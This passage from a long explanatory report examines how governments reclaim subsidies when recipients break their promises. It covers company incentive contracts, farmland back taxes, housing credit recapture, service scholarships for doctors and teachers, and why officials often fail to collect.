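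Boch suggests that companies in this position can argue that the clause is a penalty, that they had substantially performed, or that the city would be unjustly enriched. The penalty argument failed in Charlotte, and the Ohio judges rejected substantial performance, so a company would do better to negotiate a declining repayment before it signs.

### Statute or contract

Westlake might have lost if a state law hadn't filled the gap in its contract. Wisconsin's law would have helped the state much less against Foxconn. It allowed the state to reclaim credits for a year in which the company missed its employment level. If Foxconn moved its operations elsewhere, the law only stopped further credits, and any right to recover money already paid depended on the contract.

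Ohio's law sets out how much the state may reclaim in each situation. Smathers argues that this strengthens the state's position in negotiations, because officials keep their statutory powers if the two sides can't agree on a repayment schedule. The table compares Ohio's rules with Wisconsin's contracts.

| Terms | Company leaves early | Company leaves in the last year | Company misses its jobs target |
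|---|---|---|---|
| Kohl's contract, Wisconsin, 2012 | All credits | 50 percent or more | A share that falls by 5 points a year, to 50 percent |
| Foxconn contract, Wisconsin, 2017 | About 95 percent after five years, 49 percent by the eighth | 14 percent | Nothing at first, then at most about 37 percent in the sixth year and 9 percent in the last |
| Ohio's job creation tax credit | All credits | All credits, and 75 percent for three years after they end | An amount set by officials, or nothing if half the jobs exist |

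Foxconn's declining schedule addresses Boch's objection, since the longer the company performed, the smaller the share it could owe. Whether that was fair depends on when the state would have broken even. Wisconsin's Legislative Fiscal Bureau estimated that, even if Foxconn created all 13,000 jobs, the state would be $1.04 billion behind after 15 years and would need about 25 years to break even. If Foxconn had stopped operating soon after 2023, the maximum recovery of $965 million would have more than covered the state's $613 million shortfall. In 2031, the state could have recovered only $386 million and would still have been about $650 million short. If the amount a state can reclaim falls faster than the public benefits arrive, the state bears part of the loss when a company leaves early.

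The contract gave Wisconsin some protection in case the holding company it signed with had no money to repay the state. Foxconn was responsible for 75 percent of any repayment, and the holding company and Foxconn's chief executive, Terry Gou, were responsible for the rest.

Legislation can also make a clawback easier to collect. In Iowa, any repayment the state requires counts as a tax owed to the revenue department, although the law provides only that a company "may be required" to repay. In Charlotte, the court treated the repayment as a contractual debt rather than a tax because the company had chosen to accept the deal.

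When a statute sets the clawback terms, companies know them in advance, and every applicant faces the same ones. But a company with an unusual project may not be able to change them. Smathers suspects Ohio's detailed rules could put off a company like Foxconn, but Ohio hadn't published its bid, so there was no way to check.

### A promise not to expand abroad

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 uses clawbacks to protect national security rather than local jobs. The Act subsidizes semiconductor factories in the United States, and a recipient must promise not to materially expand its chip manufacturing in a "foreign country of concern", such as China or Russia, for ten years after the award. A company that breaks this promise may have to return the full award with interest, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for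 CHIPS Act Funding*. Another clawback covers joint research and technology licensing that raise national security concerns.

*Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the Commerce Department's final rule, applies the ban on expanding chip manufacturing capacity in countries of concern to members of the recipient's corporate group, so a company can't avoid a clawback by expanding through a subsidiary. The recipient must also notify the department of any planned significant transaction that would materially expand capacity in those countries, even if it believes an exception applies. Officials can then examine the plan before the factory is built, whereas a state that checks job counts learns of a shortfall only after it happens.

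Existing factories that make older, "legacy" chips can qualify for an exception. In its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) complained that the draft rule was stricter than the Act and asked for more flexibility for companies that already had such plants. Three months after issuing the final rule, the department revised its definition of "material expansion" in another Federal Register notice.

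The clawback was still in force in 2026. The eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* still included the ten-year ban in a copy of Title 15 last amended on 26 May 2026. The programme was still accepting applications. Mondaq's *CHIPS Act Funding Opportunities*, a legal update from August 2026, describes the programme's wider focus on the supply chain, including critical minerals, and notes that the clawback rule's definition of a "foreign entity of concern" still determines who is ineligible.

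A recipient that complies gives up expanding in China for ten years, however profitable that becomes. If it plans a significant expansion there, it must also keep records for the ten years and for seven years after the transaction. The rule does not guarantee a smaller repayment for partial performance, so a company that breached in the ninth year could owe as much as one that breached in the first, plus more interest. By the deterrence formula, the repayment is enough to deter a breach only if the award is large compared with what the company would earn by expanding.

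### Paying only after performance

A state that pays only after the company performs has nothing to recover if the company falls short. Much of the Foxconn deal worked this way. The company needed at least 260 employees to qualify for job credits for 2018 but had 176, so the state didn't pay it $9.5 million in credits.

Michigan's 2017 "Good Jobs" programme paid companies out of the income tax withheld from their new employees' wages, so a company that created no jobs received nothing. A company that created 500 jobs could keep up to half of this money, and one that created 3,000 well-paid jobs could keep all of it. The legislature limited the programme to $200 million. Contracts still had to let the state reclaim credits, and a company that submitted false information could also face a 10 percent penalty, a rare example of a surcharge.

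North Carolina took a similar approach with Dell, according to *Using Economic Development Incentives* (Morgan 2009). The package was worth about $280 million and largely depended on Dell creating 1,500 jobs and investing $100 million. The biggest part, a $200 million tax credit, was payable over 15 years and rose with the number of computers Dell made. The package also included $20 million for land and site preparation, which Dell needed before it could hire anyone. A state can't withhold this money until the jobs exist, so it still needs a clawback or a bond to cover it.

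Waiting for the money is expensive for an honest company. If it borrows at 8 percent, $10 million paid in five years is worth only $6.8 million today, so the state would have to promise about $14.7 million to make the deal equally attractive. For a state that borrows at 4 percent, that promise costs about $12.1 million today. Avoiding the risk of having to recover the money therefore adds about $2 million to the price of the deal. Companies understand this. Smathers quotes a text message from a Foxconn negotiator to a Wisconsin official: "Give us 200m upfront then it's a done deal."

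The company also has to trust the government to pay. Area Development's guide warns that elections can bring in officials with other priorities, and it urges companies to make sure the original terms last for the whole project. The state takes a risk as well, because it can easily promise future payments whose total is hard to estimate. Michigan stopped issuing an earlier kind of job tax credit after replacing its business tax, but it had underestimated how many of the old credits companies would redeem, and they eventually cost the state more than $9 billion.

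## What happens when a tax break or scholarship must be repaid?

Landowners who take a farm tax break and students who accept a scholarship with a duty to serve get standard terms that apply to thousands of people, unlike Foxconn and Owens-Brockway, which each had their own contract and lawyers to argue over it. The penalties vary widely. Some landowners repay a small fraction of what they gain by breaking the condition, while one doctor was billed almost seven times what she had received.

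### Back taxes on farmland

Most American states tax farmland, and often forest, on its value as a farm instead of its market price. An assessor estimates the farm value by dividing the land's yearly net income by the sum of a discount rate and the property tax rate. If that sum is 10 percent, land that earns $40 an acre has a taxable value of $400 an acre, even if a housebuilder would pay $10,000. In one neighbourhood of Bedford, New Hampshire, the town assessed one vacant tract at $10,047 an acre and a larger one at $127 (Anderson and England, *Use-Value Assessment of Rural Lands*, 2015).

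Maryland introduced this tax break in 1957, as suburbs spread around Washington and Baltimore. Other states followed, mainly to protect farmers from rising tax bills and to slow the loss of open land. If an owner later builds on the land, the state may recover some of the tax. *Current-Use Property Assessment and Land Development* (England, 2002) reports that 26 states charged back taxes for a few recent years, seven charged a percentage of the land's market value, and 15 charged nothing.

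In Virginia, when an owner switches farmland that received a tax break to a use that doesn't qualify, the county bills the tax saved in the current year and up to five earlier years, with interest. Bland County warns owners that the saving is a "deferred tax" and not a discount, so those who build later can't complain that the law is retroactive. According to Franklin County's *Roll-Back Taxes*, an owner can withdraw land from the programme without penalty at any time, but a change of use can still trigger the tax for up to six years.

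Suppose a Virginia farmer has 100 acres worth $1,000 an acre as a farm and $10,000 an acre to a developer. If the county's tax rate is 0.8 percent, the tax break saves the farmer $7,200 a year. After ten years, the farmer sells to a developer, who starts building. Six years of back taxes come to $43,200, and simple interest at 10 percent would add $10,800, for a total of $54,000. That is 6 percent of the $900,000 difference between the land's value to the developer and its value as a farm.

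### Is the charge too small?

Anderson and England think that three years of back taxes, the charge in Ohio and several other states, is unlikely to stop a farmer from selling to a developer. A simple calculation supports their view. Each year's tax saving is the tax rate multiplied by the gap between market value and farm value. Before interest, back taxes therefore recover a share of the gap equal to the tax rate times the number of years. At a 2 percent tax rate, three years of back taxes recover 6 percent of the gap, and recovering all of it would take 50 years.

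In Hamilton County, Ohio, which contains Cincinnati, land in the programme had an average market value of $4,355 an acre in 2009 and an average farm value of $655. Three years of back taxes at 2 percent of the $3,700 difference would have cost $222 an acre.

Developers can also take the tax break on land they don't plan to farm for long. The law firm Archer notes in *Farmland Roll-Back Tax Appeal* that New Jersey developers often use the farm assessment for land they are holding for later construction. New Jersey recovers the savings from the current year and the two before it, so a developer who holds a field for ten years keeps seven years' savings. Qualifying can require little farming. Until a 2013 reform, an owner with five acres needed only $500 a year in sales. Former governor Christie Whitman drew criticism for qualifying her two estates by selling firewood to relatives and friends.

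American Property Tax Counsel's *Texas Rollback Tax Is a Potential Dealbreaker* warns that the tax can be heavy and that some developers don't know about it. Texas Realtors' *Change of Use Taxes* calls it "counterproductive to development", though estate agents have an obvious interest in lower charges on land sales. In 2019, Texas cut the rollback period from five years to three and the interest rate from 7 to 5 percent, according to Altus Group's *Texas property tax rollback agricultural use land designation*. Even a charge that surprises some developers can be too small to deter those who budgeted for it.

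But the full gap between market and farm value overstates the breach gain. A farmer who doesn't sell this year can sell next year, perhaps for more, so the charge only has to outweigh the gain from developing now instead of later. England and Mohr, in *Land Development and Current Use Assessment*, modelled this choice in 2003. Their owner has a field at the edge of a growing city and chooses when to develop it. She waits until

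(1 − τ/r)c + n + rP − P′ = (1 − τ/(r − g))u

The left side is the value of waiting another year. The field earns farm income c, and she values enjoying the open land at n. Waiting saves her a year's interest, rP, on the charge for developing, P, but the charge may also grow by P′. The right side is the yearly rent from developed land, u, which grows at the rate g. The terms containing the property tax rate, τ, and the discount rate, r, subtract the tax she would pay in each case.

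Suppose the field earns $40 an acre, the discount rate is 8 percent, the property tax is 2 percent, urban rents grow 3 percent a year, and the owner has no sentimental attachment to the land. If she paid tax on the market value, she would develop the field when the urban rent reached $40. With the farm tax break and no charge for developing, she waits until it reaches $50, which takes 7.4 years. Applying the model to other charges gives these delays:

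| Charge for developing the land | Delay compared with no tax break |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 years |
| Three years of back taxes, without interest | 8.0 years |
| Six years of back taxes, without interest | 8.4 years |
| 10 percent of market value | 13.5 years |
| 20 percent of market value | 21.0 years |

In this example, the tax break accounts for most of the delay in development, and back taxes add a year or less. Three years of back taxes cost only about $28 an acre, and the bill grows as the land gains value, which gives the owner a reason to pay it sooner. A charge of 10 percent of market value would be about $120 an acre. New Hampshire charges 10 percent, and Vermont charges 20 percent on land enrolled for ten years or less and 10 percent after that.

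England and Mohr point out that a charge on developing land delays development most effectively if it falls over time, but in most states it rises. In Rhode Island, by contrast, the charge is 10 percent of market value for the first six years and then declines to zero after about 15, so waiting makes development cheaper.

A large charge also discourages owners from enrolling. If the state took back all the tax saved, with interest, the tax break would only be a loan, and an owner who had put off building to keep it would end up worse off. In England and Mohr's model, nobody would enrol on those terms. In the example, a 10 percent charge would keep out owners whose fields were less than about five years from being worth developing, which are the fields most at risk, but owners who expect to farm for decades would still join.

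### Does the charge delay development in practice?

California's experience fits that prediction. Under the state's Williamson Act of 1965, an owner gets the tax break by signing a contract not to develop the land for at least ten years. The contract renews automatically every year, and an owner who gives notice must wait nine years for it to end. Leaving immediately requires the local government's permission and a payment of 12.5 percent of the land's market value. Half of California's farmland was in the programme by 2009. But Anderson and England cite two studies from the 1970s that found owners were less likely to join where they could expect to sell to developers at a profit, and that most of the enrolled land was away from development.

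The best evidence of a delay comes from Kansas, which adopted use-value assessment in 1989. *A Tale of Two Borders* (Bigelow and Kuethe, 2020) compared matched plots of land across the state's borders, before and after the change, and found that the policy reduced development around Kansas City. England had listed Kansas among the states that charged nothing, so the tax saving probably caused the reduction, as it does in most of the worked example.

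Anderson and England's review of the research found that some programmes appeared to slow development, but none could prevent it permanently. Blewett and Lane (1988) write in *Development Rights and the Differential Assessment of Agricultural Land* that the tax break "in essence leases development rights" from the owner, who can end the lease when a good offer arrives. Won (2026) adds that the effect depends on whether zoning rules are credible and how strong demand for building land is.

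None of these studies separates the effect of the charge from the effect of the tax break. England suggested that owners in New Jersey and Wisconsin, who owed only two years of back taxes, would develop their land sooner than owners in Delaware or Indiana, who could owe ten. He called this a hypothesis that still needed testing with land-use data. That would be a good test because it would compare owners with similar tax breaks but different clawbacks.

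### A recapture rule for housing

The recapture rule for the federal low-income housing tax credit matches the gain from breaking the commitment much better. The owner of a qualifying building claims credits for ten years but must provide low-income housing for 15, according to the IRS (2025) guide for auditors. After that, a state agency enforces the housing condition for at least another 15 years.

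The low-income housing tax credit pays owners over ten years for 15 years of affordable housing, so an owner claims a tenth of the total each year but earns only a fifteenth. The difference is one-third of each year's credit. According to A.J. Johnson Consulting Services' *Recapture* (2016), the IRS takes back that third of every credit already claimed if the building stops qualifying in the first 11 years. The share falls to 4/15 in year 12 and reaches 1/15 in year 15, as the owner provides the housing the government has already paid for.

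Suppose a building receives $1 million in tax credits a year. If the owner converts it to luxury flats at the start of year 8, the IRS takes back $2.33 million of the $7 million claimed so far, and the owner loses the remaining $3 million in credits. If the owner converts it at the start of year 11, after claiming all $10 million, the IRS takes back $3.33 million. For a conversion in year 15, the amount falls to $667,000.

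From year 11 onwards, the owner owes $667,000 for each year left in the promise. Breaking the promise is profitable only if the flats could earn more than that each year in extra rent, about $556 a month per flat. The owner's tax bill for the year includes the repayment, so the IRS doesn't have to negotiate with a company it recruited.

The rule makes little allowance for bad luck. The Habitat Group, which publishes guidance for housing managers, warns that a sale or foreclosure can trigger recapture if the buyer isn't expected to keep the building as low-income housing. This gives owners a strong reason to rescue a struggling project before a lender takes it. There is no reliable count of recaptures to show how often they fail, so the case for the rule rests on its design and on managers' efforts to comply.

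### Doctors who don't serve

The National Health Service Corps pays for medical students' training in exchange for work in places that are short of doctors. Until October 1977, a doctor who broke the agreement had to return the award with interest, according to OpenJurist's *United States v. M Duffy*. Congress then tripled the penalty. The formula in U.S. Code's *42 USC 254o* is

A = 3φ(t − s)/t

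Here φ is the award plus interest, t is the number of months the doctor owes, and s is the number served. A doctor who received $100,000 including interest, owed four years of service and left after one would have to pay $225,000, normally within a year of the breach. A doctor who never started serving would owe $300,000.

Barbara Vanhorn received $26,582 in scholarship money between 1977 and 1980 but didn't complete the required service. The government agreed to suspend collection if she worked at a clinic in Amarillo, Texas, but she never reported there. It gave her another chance in 1988, and she failed to secure an approved post. The government then sued for about $184,000, of which about $80,000 was triple the original award and the rest was interest (*United States v. Barbara Vanhorn*, Fourth Circuit, 1994). The appeals court upheld the judgment and ruled that ordinary contract defences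 couldn't relieve her of the debt.

A recipient who must repay three times an award can still gain by breaking the commitment. In Casebriefsco's *United States v. Hayes*, a student with two awards totalling $29,545 left a residency in internal medicine for one in dermatology. She asked to serve as a dermatologist, and the government refused. Three times the awards was $88,635 before interest. Spread over a 30-year career at a discount rate of 8 percent, that is about $7,900 a year, so she would come out ahead if dermatology paid her more than that over internal medicine. The penalty would be a much stronger deterrent for a doctor who only wanted to skip two years in a remote town.

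The National Health Service Corps also repays the loans of qualified clinicians who agree to serve, and ties the penalty to the time left. Under an archived version of the terms, a clinician who left early owed the money paid for the unserved period, plus $7,500 for each missing month and interest, with a minimum of $31,000. A clinician who received $50,000 for two years and left halfway through would owe $115,000 before interest. The monthly charge matches the gain from leaving better than a multiple of the award does, because what a clinician earns elsewhere depends on how many months she skips. The minimum also discourages her from leaving just before the end.

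The U.S. Code's *Offset of payments to individuals to collect past-due obligations* provides for deducting doctors' debts from their Medicare payments, which many need for their income. Federal law also requires the National Health Service Corps to clearly explain the damages to applicants before they sign.

The programme is less generous to people with good reasons for leaving. Hall Approved's *United States v. Hugelmeyer* describes a recipient who left after a year. The government argued that his reasons were irrelevant because the statute covers a breach "for any reason", though regulations do allow it to waive, suspend or cancel the debt in some circumstances. These lawsuits are a poor guide to how many doctors default, since those who served or paid promptly don't appear in them. To judge the effect of tripling the penalty, researchers would need to compare default rates for students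 who signed before and after October 1977 and account for other changes in the programme.

### Teachers who lost grants over paperwork

The federal TEACH Grant gives trainee teachers up to $4,000 a year. In return, they must teach for four years in a high-need field within eight years of finishing their studies, and certify each year that they are meeting the terms or intend to, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teachers whose federal grants turned into loans feel betrayed, NPR reports* (2018). They must also teach in a school that serves low-income families. If a teacher misses a condition, the grant becomes a federal loan.

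The most a student could normally owe after four years of grants is $16,000 plus interest. A teacher who could earn $5,000 more a year elsewhere would gain $20,000 by skipping the four years of required teaching, so the penalty is a weak deterrent. A student who never intended to teach could treat the grant as a loan.

The government could convert a grant into a loan because a certificate was missing, without finding out whether the teacher had broken the promise. Most clawbacks let recipients keep the money if nobody checks, but this one took it from teachers who didn't send the certificate, even if they were teaching every day.

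The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2015 that about 36,000 of more than 112,000 recipients had seen their grants become loans. The Education Department didn't collect information on why this happened. The GAO also found that the department's contractor had wrongly converted 2,252 recipients' grants to loans between August 2013 and September 2014.

By 2018, almost two-thirds of TEACH Grant recipients had ended up with a loan, according to New America's *Almost Two-Thirds of TEACH Grant Recipients Wound Up With a Loan*. A government study that year surveyed people whose grants had become loans. Bidwell, a reporter for the association of student aid administrators, wrote that 32 percent hadn't understood the service requirements, nearly one in five hadn't known about the annual certificate, and 9 percent had forgotten it. Another 13 percent had trouble with the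 process.

In the same survey, 17 percent of respondents said they had already completed their service, and 15 percent said they were likely to. Education Week's *Thousands of Compliant Teachers Forced to Repay Federal TEACH Grants* (2018) reported these figures, along with a warning that some respondents might have misunderstood the questions or the status of their grants. If the answers are accurate, 17 percent of almost two-thirds means that about one recipient in nine completed the service and was still billed.

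The department's records suggest an error rate of the same order. When it hired a new contractor, FedLoan, it told FedLoan to contact 10,776 people whose grants the previous contractor had probably converted to loans by mistake, according to NPR's *Senators to DeVos on TEACH Grant Debacle* (2018). That is almost a tenth of the 112,000 recipients in the GAO's report. Several years later, 19 senators complained that they still couldn't tell whether anyone had corrected the mistakes. Citing NPR's reporting, the advocacy group Public Citizen said in *U.S. Department of Education Must Overhaul Mismanaged College Grant Program* that only 15 percent had their grants restored.

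The certification form for TEACH Grants may not have been legally enforceable. US law protects people from penalties for not completing a federal form that lacks a valid control number. The *TEACH Grant Issue Paper* (2019) argued that the Education Department had used a confusing form without the required clearance for a decade, and that its plan to replace the form did not help teachers who had already lost their grants.

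The department eventually identified about 16,000 recipients who might qualify for a correction, the Daily Herald reported. It would automatically turn loans back into grants for teachers who had been on track but missed the certification deadline. It also decided to give everyone the same annual deadline.

A late correction can't undo all the harm. Federal student loan limits are meant to keep borrowers from taking on too much debt, but a grant that becomes a loan years later can push a teacher over them. Public Citizen warned that this could lead to default, damaged credit and deductions from wages.

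### Severity and mistakes

The four schemes differ in how well the penalty fits the breach gain, and in who ends up paying:

| Scheme | Penalty compared with breach gain | How easy a breach is to see | Harm to people who kept or tried to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back taxes on farmland | Small, about 6 percent of the gap in the examples | New houses are obvious, sham farming is not | Probably low, apart from miscalculated bills |
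| Housing credit | Falls in step with the years remaining | Foreclosures are public, but ineligible tenants may take an audit to find | Owners can lose credits through foreclosure |
| National Health Service Corps | Large for a doctor who skips a posting, but perhaps too small for one who wants a lucrative specialty | A doctor is absent from an approved post | A doctor who can't serve may owe triple |
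| TEACH Grant | The grant plus interest, often less than the gain | Schools know who teaches there, but the department relied on forms | Thousands of teachers probably lost grants by mistake |

The deterrence formula can include mistakes. If w is the chance that a person who keeps the promise still has to repay, the condition becomes

(p − w) × R ≥ G

If the repayment R is $16,000, every breach leads to repayment, and the chance w of mistakenly billing a teacher who serves is one in ten, the incentive to serve is worth $14,400, instead of $16,000 without mistakes. That is a small loss of deterrence, but a teacher who serves all four years has a one-in-ten chance of a $16,000 debt. If the Education Department had copied the Corps and charged triple, the incentive would have risen to $43,200 and each mistaken bill to $48,000.

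It would therefore have been better to let teachers prove their service at any time before the eight years ran out, and to check with their schools before sending a bill. States have more room to raise the charge for developing farmland, because an assessor is unlikely to mistake farmland for housing. Higher charges would fall mainly on owners who had chosen to build, but England and Mohr's model predicts that fewer owners of land near cities would sign up.

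## Why do governments often fail to collect?

The Education Department billed thousands of teachers who had probably kept their promises. Officials in charge of company subsidies often make the opposite mistake and let off companies that broke theirs. In the year to June 2025, 39 of 60 companies that had promised jobs to Ohio in return for loans or tax credits were behind on their commitments, according to the Ohio Auditor of State's *Report Shows Lack of Compliance Among Companies that Received State Loans* (2025). The auditor also checked what the state had done about companies that fell short in earlier years:

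| Year the deal closed | Tax-credit companies that fell short | Of these, faced no action | Loan recipients that faced no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 15 | 4 |
| 2022 | 33 | 16 | 7 of 8 |
| 2023 | 28 | 8 | 8 of 8 |

Over the three years, Ohio acted against 53 (58 percent) of the 92 tax-credit companies that fell short. The earlier clawback example assumed a 70 percent chance of action. At Ohio's rate, p in that example would drop from 0.5 to about 0.41, and the state would need to bill about $217 million, instead of $180 million, to deter a firm that gains $90 million by breaking its promise.

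### A threat that is hard to carry out

Before a company signs, the state wants it to believe that breaking its promise will cost it money. Once the plant is running, officials have reasons not to collect the penalty. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which one side benefits from making a threat in advance but would be hurt by carrying it out, and the other side knows this.

The company in the first section took $10 million for 500 jobs, created 300 and owes $4 million. Officials can bill the company for that money, but they may worry that it will close the site in response. If they value each remaining job at the $20,000 the state paid for it, a closure would lose them $6 million. They should then drop the bill only if sending it has more than a two-in-three chance of causing a closure, which seems unlikely for a debt of this size. However, the $4 million goes to the treasury,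 while the governor who opened the plant has to admit that it fell short. If the governor would give up $2 million of public money to avoid that embarrassment, any chance of closure above one in three is enough for the governor to prefer dropping the bill.

Before signing, a company can anticipate why a government might not collect the penalty. It doesn't need to threaten to leave, because officials will consider that risk themselves.

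Officials' fear that collecting a penalty will drive a company away is probably exaggerated when the company is healthy. The company owes the penalty whether it stays or leaves, and many contracts charge more for leaving, so it gains nothing by closing a profitable plant in protest. It can bargain better with its next project, which it can build in another state. Greg LeRoy, who runs Good Jobs First, told The American Prospect that some officials are so nervous about their state's image with business that they "find it hard to pull the trigger even when they should".

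LeRoy also argues that no evidence shows clawbacks scare companies away, and he lists some large recoveries. Philips Semiconductor repaid $13 million to Albuquerque in 2002, Pfizer repaid $24.7 million to New York City in 2010, and Walmart repaid $1.7 million to Ohio in 2009. His group campaigns for clawbacks, so he had a reason to pick successes. The commitment problem is also worst when a company misses its target but stays. Philips and Walmart had closed their plants and Pfizer had moved jobs to other states, so officials had much less to lose by demanding repayment.

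*Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues, 2012), Good Jobs First's review of 238 state programmes, began partly as an attempt to measure this reluctance. When Good Jobs First asked agencies how often they penalized companies, many claimed to have no data or wouldn't share it. Some officials seemed to overstate how tough they were, while others seemed to understate it to protect the state's "business climate".

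The researchers had to rely on the written rules and on what agencies published. In 53 programmes, officials could choose whether to impose a penalty. Another 31 had mandatory penalties but accepted excuses such as an economic downturn, an "act of God" or a good-faith effort. Only 14 programmes, in eight states, named the companies they had penalized. Ten years later, *Financial Exposure* (Tarczynska, Wen and Furtado, 2022) found that 16 of 250 major state programmes fully disclosed clawbacks and other enforcement. The two reviews used different criteria, but the share of programmes was about 6 percent in both.

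### Private renegotiation in Texas

The best evidence on how companies avoid clawbacks comes from the Texas Enterprise Fund, which gives cash grants to companies choosing between Texas and another state. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the state House must all approve each grant. By 2017, the fund had awarded just over $600 million. The governor's office lists clawbacks on its website.

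In November 2017, two political scientists asked the office for every application and contract since the fund began in 2003. Jensen and Thrall explain in *Who's Afraid of Sunlight?* that the companies had ten days to object, and that a Texas Supreme Court ruling allowed them to withhold records that would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Companies contested disclosure of 45 of the 164 grant contracts.

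Texas does enforce its contracts to some extent. Between 2003 and 2017, 61 firms paid clawbacks, though the sums may have been small. Good Jobs First counted at least $1.3 million in clawbacks from 12 projects between 2004 and 2009, or about $108,000 each, while the average grant up to 2017 was about $4 million.

Jensen and Thrall also learned that the state had amended 56 of the contracts. As far as they know, neither the state nor the press had reported this. They obtained 48 of the amendments, and most of these reduced the number of jobs a company had to create, gave it more time or made the jobs easier to count. In one case, the state lowered the target a day before the deadline.

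Comerica, a bank, had received $3.5 million to move its headquarters to Dallas and create 200 jobs there. In 2012, it won the right to count jobs at two of its subsidiaries. It could also count 15 executives, including the chief executive, as new jobs if they moved to Dallas or Houston. Continental Automotive kept its targets but got two more years to meet them.

Lockheed Martin's 2008 amendment cut its target from 800 jobs to 550 and its grant from $5.48 million to $4 million. The original deal paid $6,850 per job, so a proportional cut would have left the company with about $3.77 million. Renegotiating therefore left Lockheed only about $230,000 better off than a proportional clawback without interest would have. It also kept the company off the governor's public list for the 250 jobs cut from the target.

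Jensen and Thrall think this is why companies renegotiate even when they have to accept a smaller grant. In their statistical analysis, firms with amended contracts were 15 to 24 percent more likely to contest disclosure, while firms that had paid clawbacks were 12 to 15 percent less likely. They reason that firms that have paid clawbacks have little left to hide because their failure is already public.

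If they are right, publicity is itself a penalty and belongs in N, the term in the deterrence formula for everything that discourages a breach other than the repayment. Texas published clawbacks but not amendments, so a company could give up a similar amount of money by amending its agreement and avoid the publicity.

However, Jensen and Thrall call their research observational and exploratory. They set out to study the grant programme, not secrecy, and had no clear theory before they collected the data. The sample is small, and some of their results lose statistical significance when they account for other differences between the firms. They also had no independent figures on how many jobs the companies had created.

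The individual amendments fit the theory less well than the overall result does. Two of the 11 firms that reduced their job targets contested disclosure, as did one of the 13 that delayed them. Both rates are below the average of about 27 percent for all the contracts. Jensen and Thrall point out that most of these firms later paid clawbacks, nine in the first group and eight in the second, so their failures were already public. Firms that had widened the definition of a job were the most likely to contest disclosure, and only three of the seven that did had paid a clawback.

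Another explanation is that companies with active lawyers negotiate amendments when they are in trouble and also contest records requests out of habit. Apple's law firm objected to releasing almost everything in the company's application, including information that was already public. A survey of companies offered a choice between a public clawback and a private amendment would help separate the two explanations.

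### Lowering the target in New York and Ohio

New York's Excelsior Jobs Program should have been much less exposed to the commitment problem, because it pays companies only after they perform. A company reports its jobs and investment each year and gets a tax credit if it has met at least 75 percent of its commitments.

But officials can still change the target. The New York State Comptroller audited 25 companies with 39 credits worth $4.84 million. In four cases, Empire State Development, the agency that runs the programme, had lowered a company's job commitment to match the number of jobs it had created. The three companies received $358,329 more than they would have under the original terms.

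The agency reduced one company's commitment for 2012 from 600 jobs to 363, and the auditors could find no reason for the change. The company needed 450 jobs to reach 75 percent of its original target, so at 363 it should have received nothing.

The agency replied that the auditors had misunderstood the programme and the law behind it. The Comptroller answered that the agency's internal auditors had reported similar problems more than three years earlier. The extra credits were only about 7 percent of the total in the sample, but the agency had also paid out most of the money without keeping evidence that companies had earned it. The auditors found complete supporting documents for only eight of the 39 credits.

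The audit also covered Muller Quaker Dairy, a yogurt maker part-owned by PepsiCo, which closed its plant in Batavia after the agency approved more than $550,000 in credits. According to Westfair Online, the Comptroller said that at least $247,000 of this was excess. New York's problems with oversight have continued. *DiNapoli New York's high-tech job programs still fall short on oversight* (2025) reports that a follow-up to the Comptroller's 2020 audit of the state's high-tech job programmes found only partial progress on the main recommendations.

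If an agency drops a requirement before anyone checks it, recipients will count as compliant and the agency will have no penalties to collect. The Ohio Attorney General's *2019 Economic Development Accountability Report* says that the state's development agency did this with grants for roads that serve new business sites, reducing or removing job requirements from earlier grants so that the recipients would count as compliant. None of the 34 road grants that the review team evaluated in 2018 required any jobs, whereas more than 63 percent had in 2015.

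### When officials want the money but can't get it

In 2004, state and local governments in North Carolina offered about $280 million in incentives to attract a Dell factory. When Dell announced in October 2009 that it would close the factory, the governor said that "every red cent" had to come back. Dell returned about $26 million in local subsidies and a $1.5 million state grant, but kept about $6 million in tax credits, arguing that it had earned them by meeting the job targets in earlier years. The state had passed the law hastily, under pressure from Dell, and the law was unclear about who was right. In 2011, Evergreen Solar announced that it would close its Massachusetts factory because it couldn't compete with Chinese producers. The state expected to recover only $3 million of the $21 million in grants it had given the company.

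Rhode Island had trouble collecting from 38 Studios because the company had run out of money. In 2010, the state guaranteed $75 million in loans to the video-game company, whose head, the former baseball player Curt Schilling, promised 450 jobs. Two years later the company went bankrupt, and Rhode Island had to seek repayment alongside the other creditors.

Loan guarantees are particularly hard to claw back. The state pays out only when the company can't repay its lenders, which is also when it is least able to repay the state.

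A tougher clause adds little once a company is bankrupt. Suppose the company has $20 million left and owes $75 million to the state and $75 million to other creditors, all with equal priority. The state gets $10 million. If the contract had added a $75 million surcharge and the court allowed it, the state would get $13.3 million, and the extra would come from the other creditors. If a bank had lent against the company's equipment, the bank would be paid first from the sale of that equipment, and the state might get nothing.

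The prospect of bankruptcy also makes the commitment problem worse. Officials have a good reason to wait if demanding repayment could bankrupt a struggling company. But the company spends its remaining cash while they wait, so the state may lose both the jobs and the money.

### The case for leniency

Sometimes officials are right to wait. If a recession leaves the company in the first section short of cash, a $4 million bill could force it to close. The state might then recover $1 million and lose 300 jobs that it valued at $6 million. If the state gives the company two more years, it keeps those jobs and may get the other 200 when the market recovers. The Texas amendments include a plausible example. Martifer-Hirschfield Energy had until the end of January 2009, in the middle of a deep recession, to report on its first ten jobs. An amendment signed on the due date gave it until April.

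A state may also care more about the total number of jobs than about each contract. When Ohio's Attorney General criticized the development agency in 2020, its spokesman replied that companies with commitments due in 2018 had together created 26,486 jobs, more than promised, and had exceeded their payroll and investment targets (Associated Press (2020)). On this view, the state can accept that some projects will always fail as long as others make up for them. But extra hiring at one company doesn't repay the loan of another that hired nobody. The noncompliant loan recipients in that year's review had received $13.9 million.

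Leniency weakens deterrence because companies learn to expect it. If they expect a private amendment that costs them nothing in half of the cases the state would otherwise act on, the clawback has to double to deter them, just as it does when half of the cheats successfully blame the market. An amendment that reduces the grant in line with the number of jobs, like Lockheed's, weakens deterrence much less because the company still gives up money.

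### What governments have tried

The simplest remedy is to take the decision away from officials. In 2012, 94 of the 238 programmes that Good Jobs First reviewed had mandatory penalties with no exceptions. The housing credit in the previous section works similarly.

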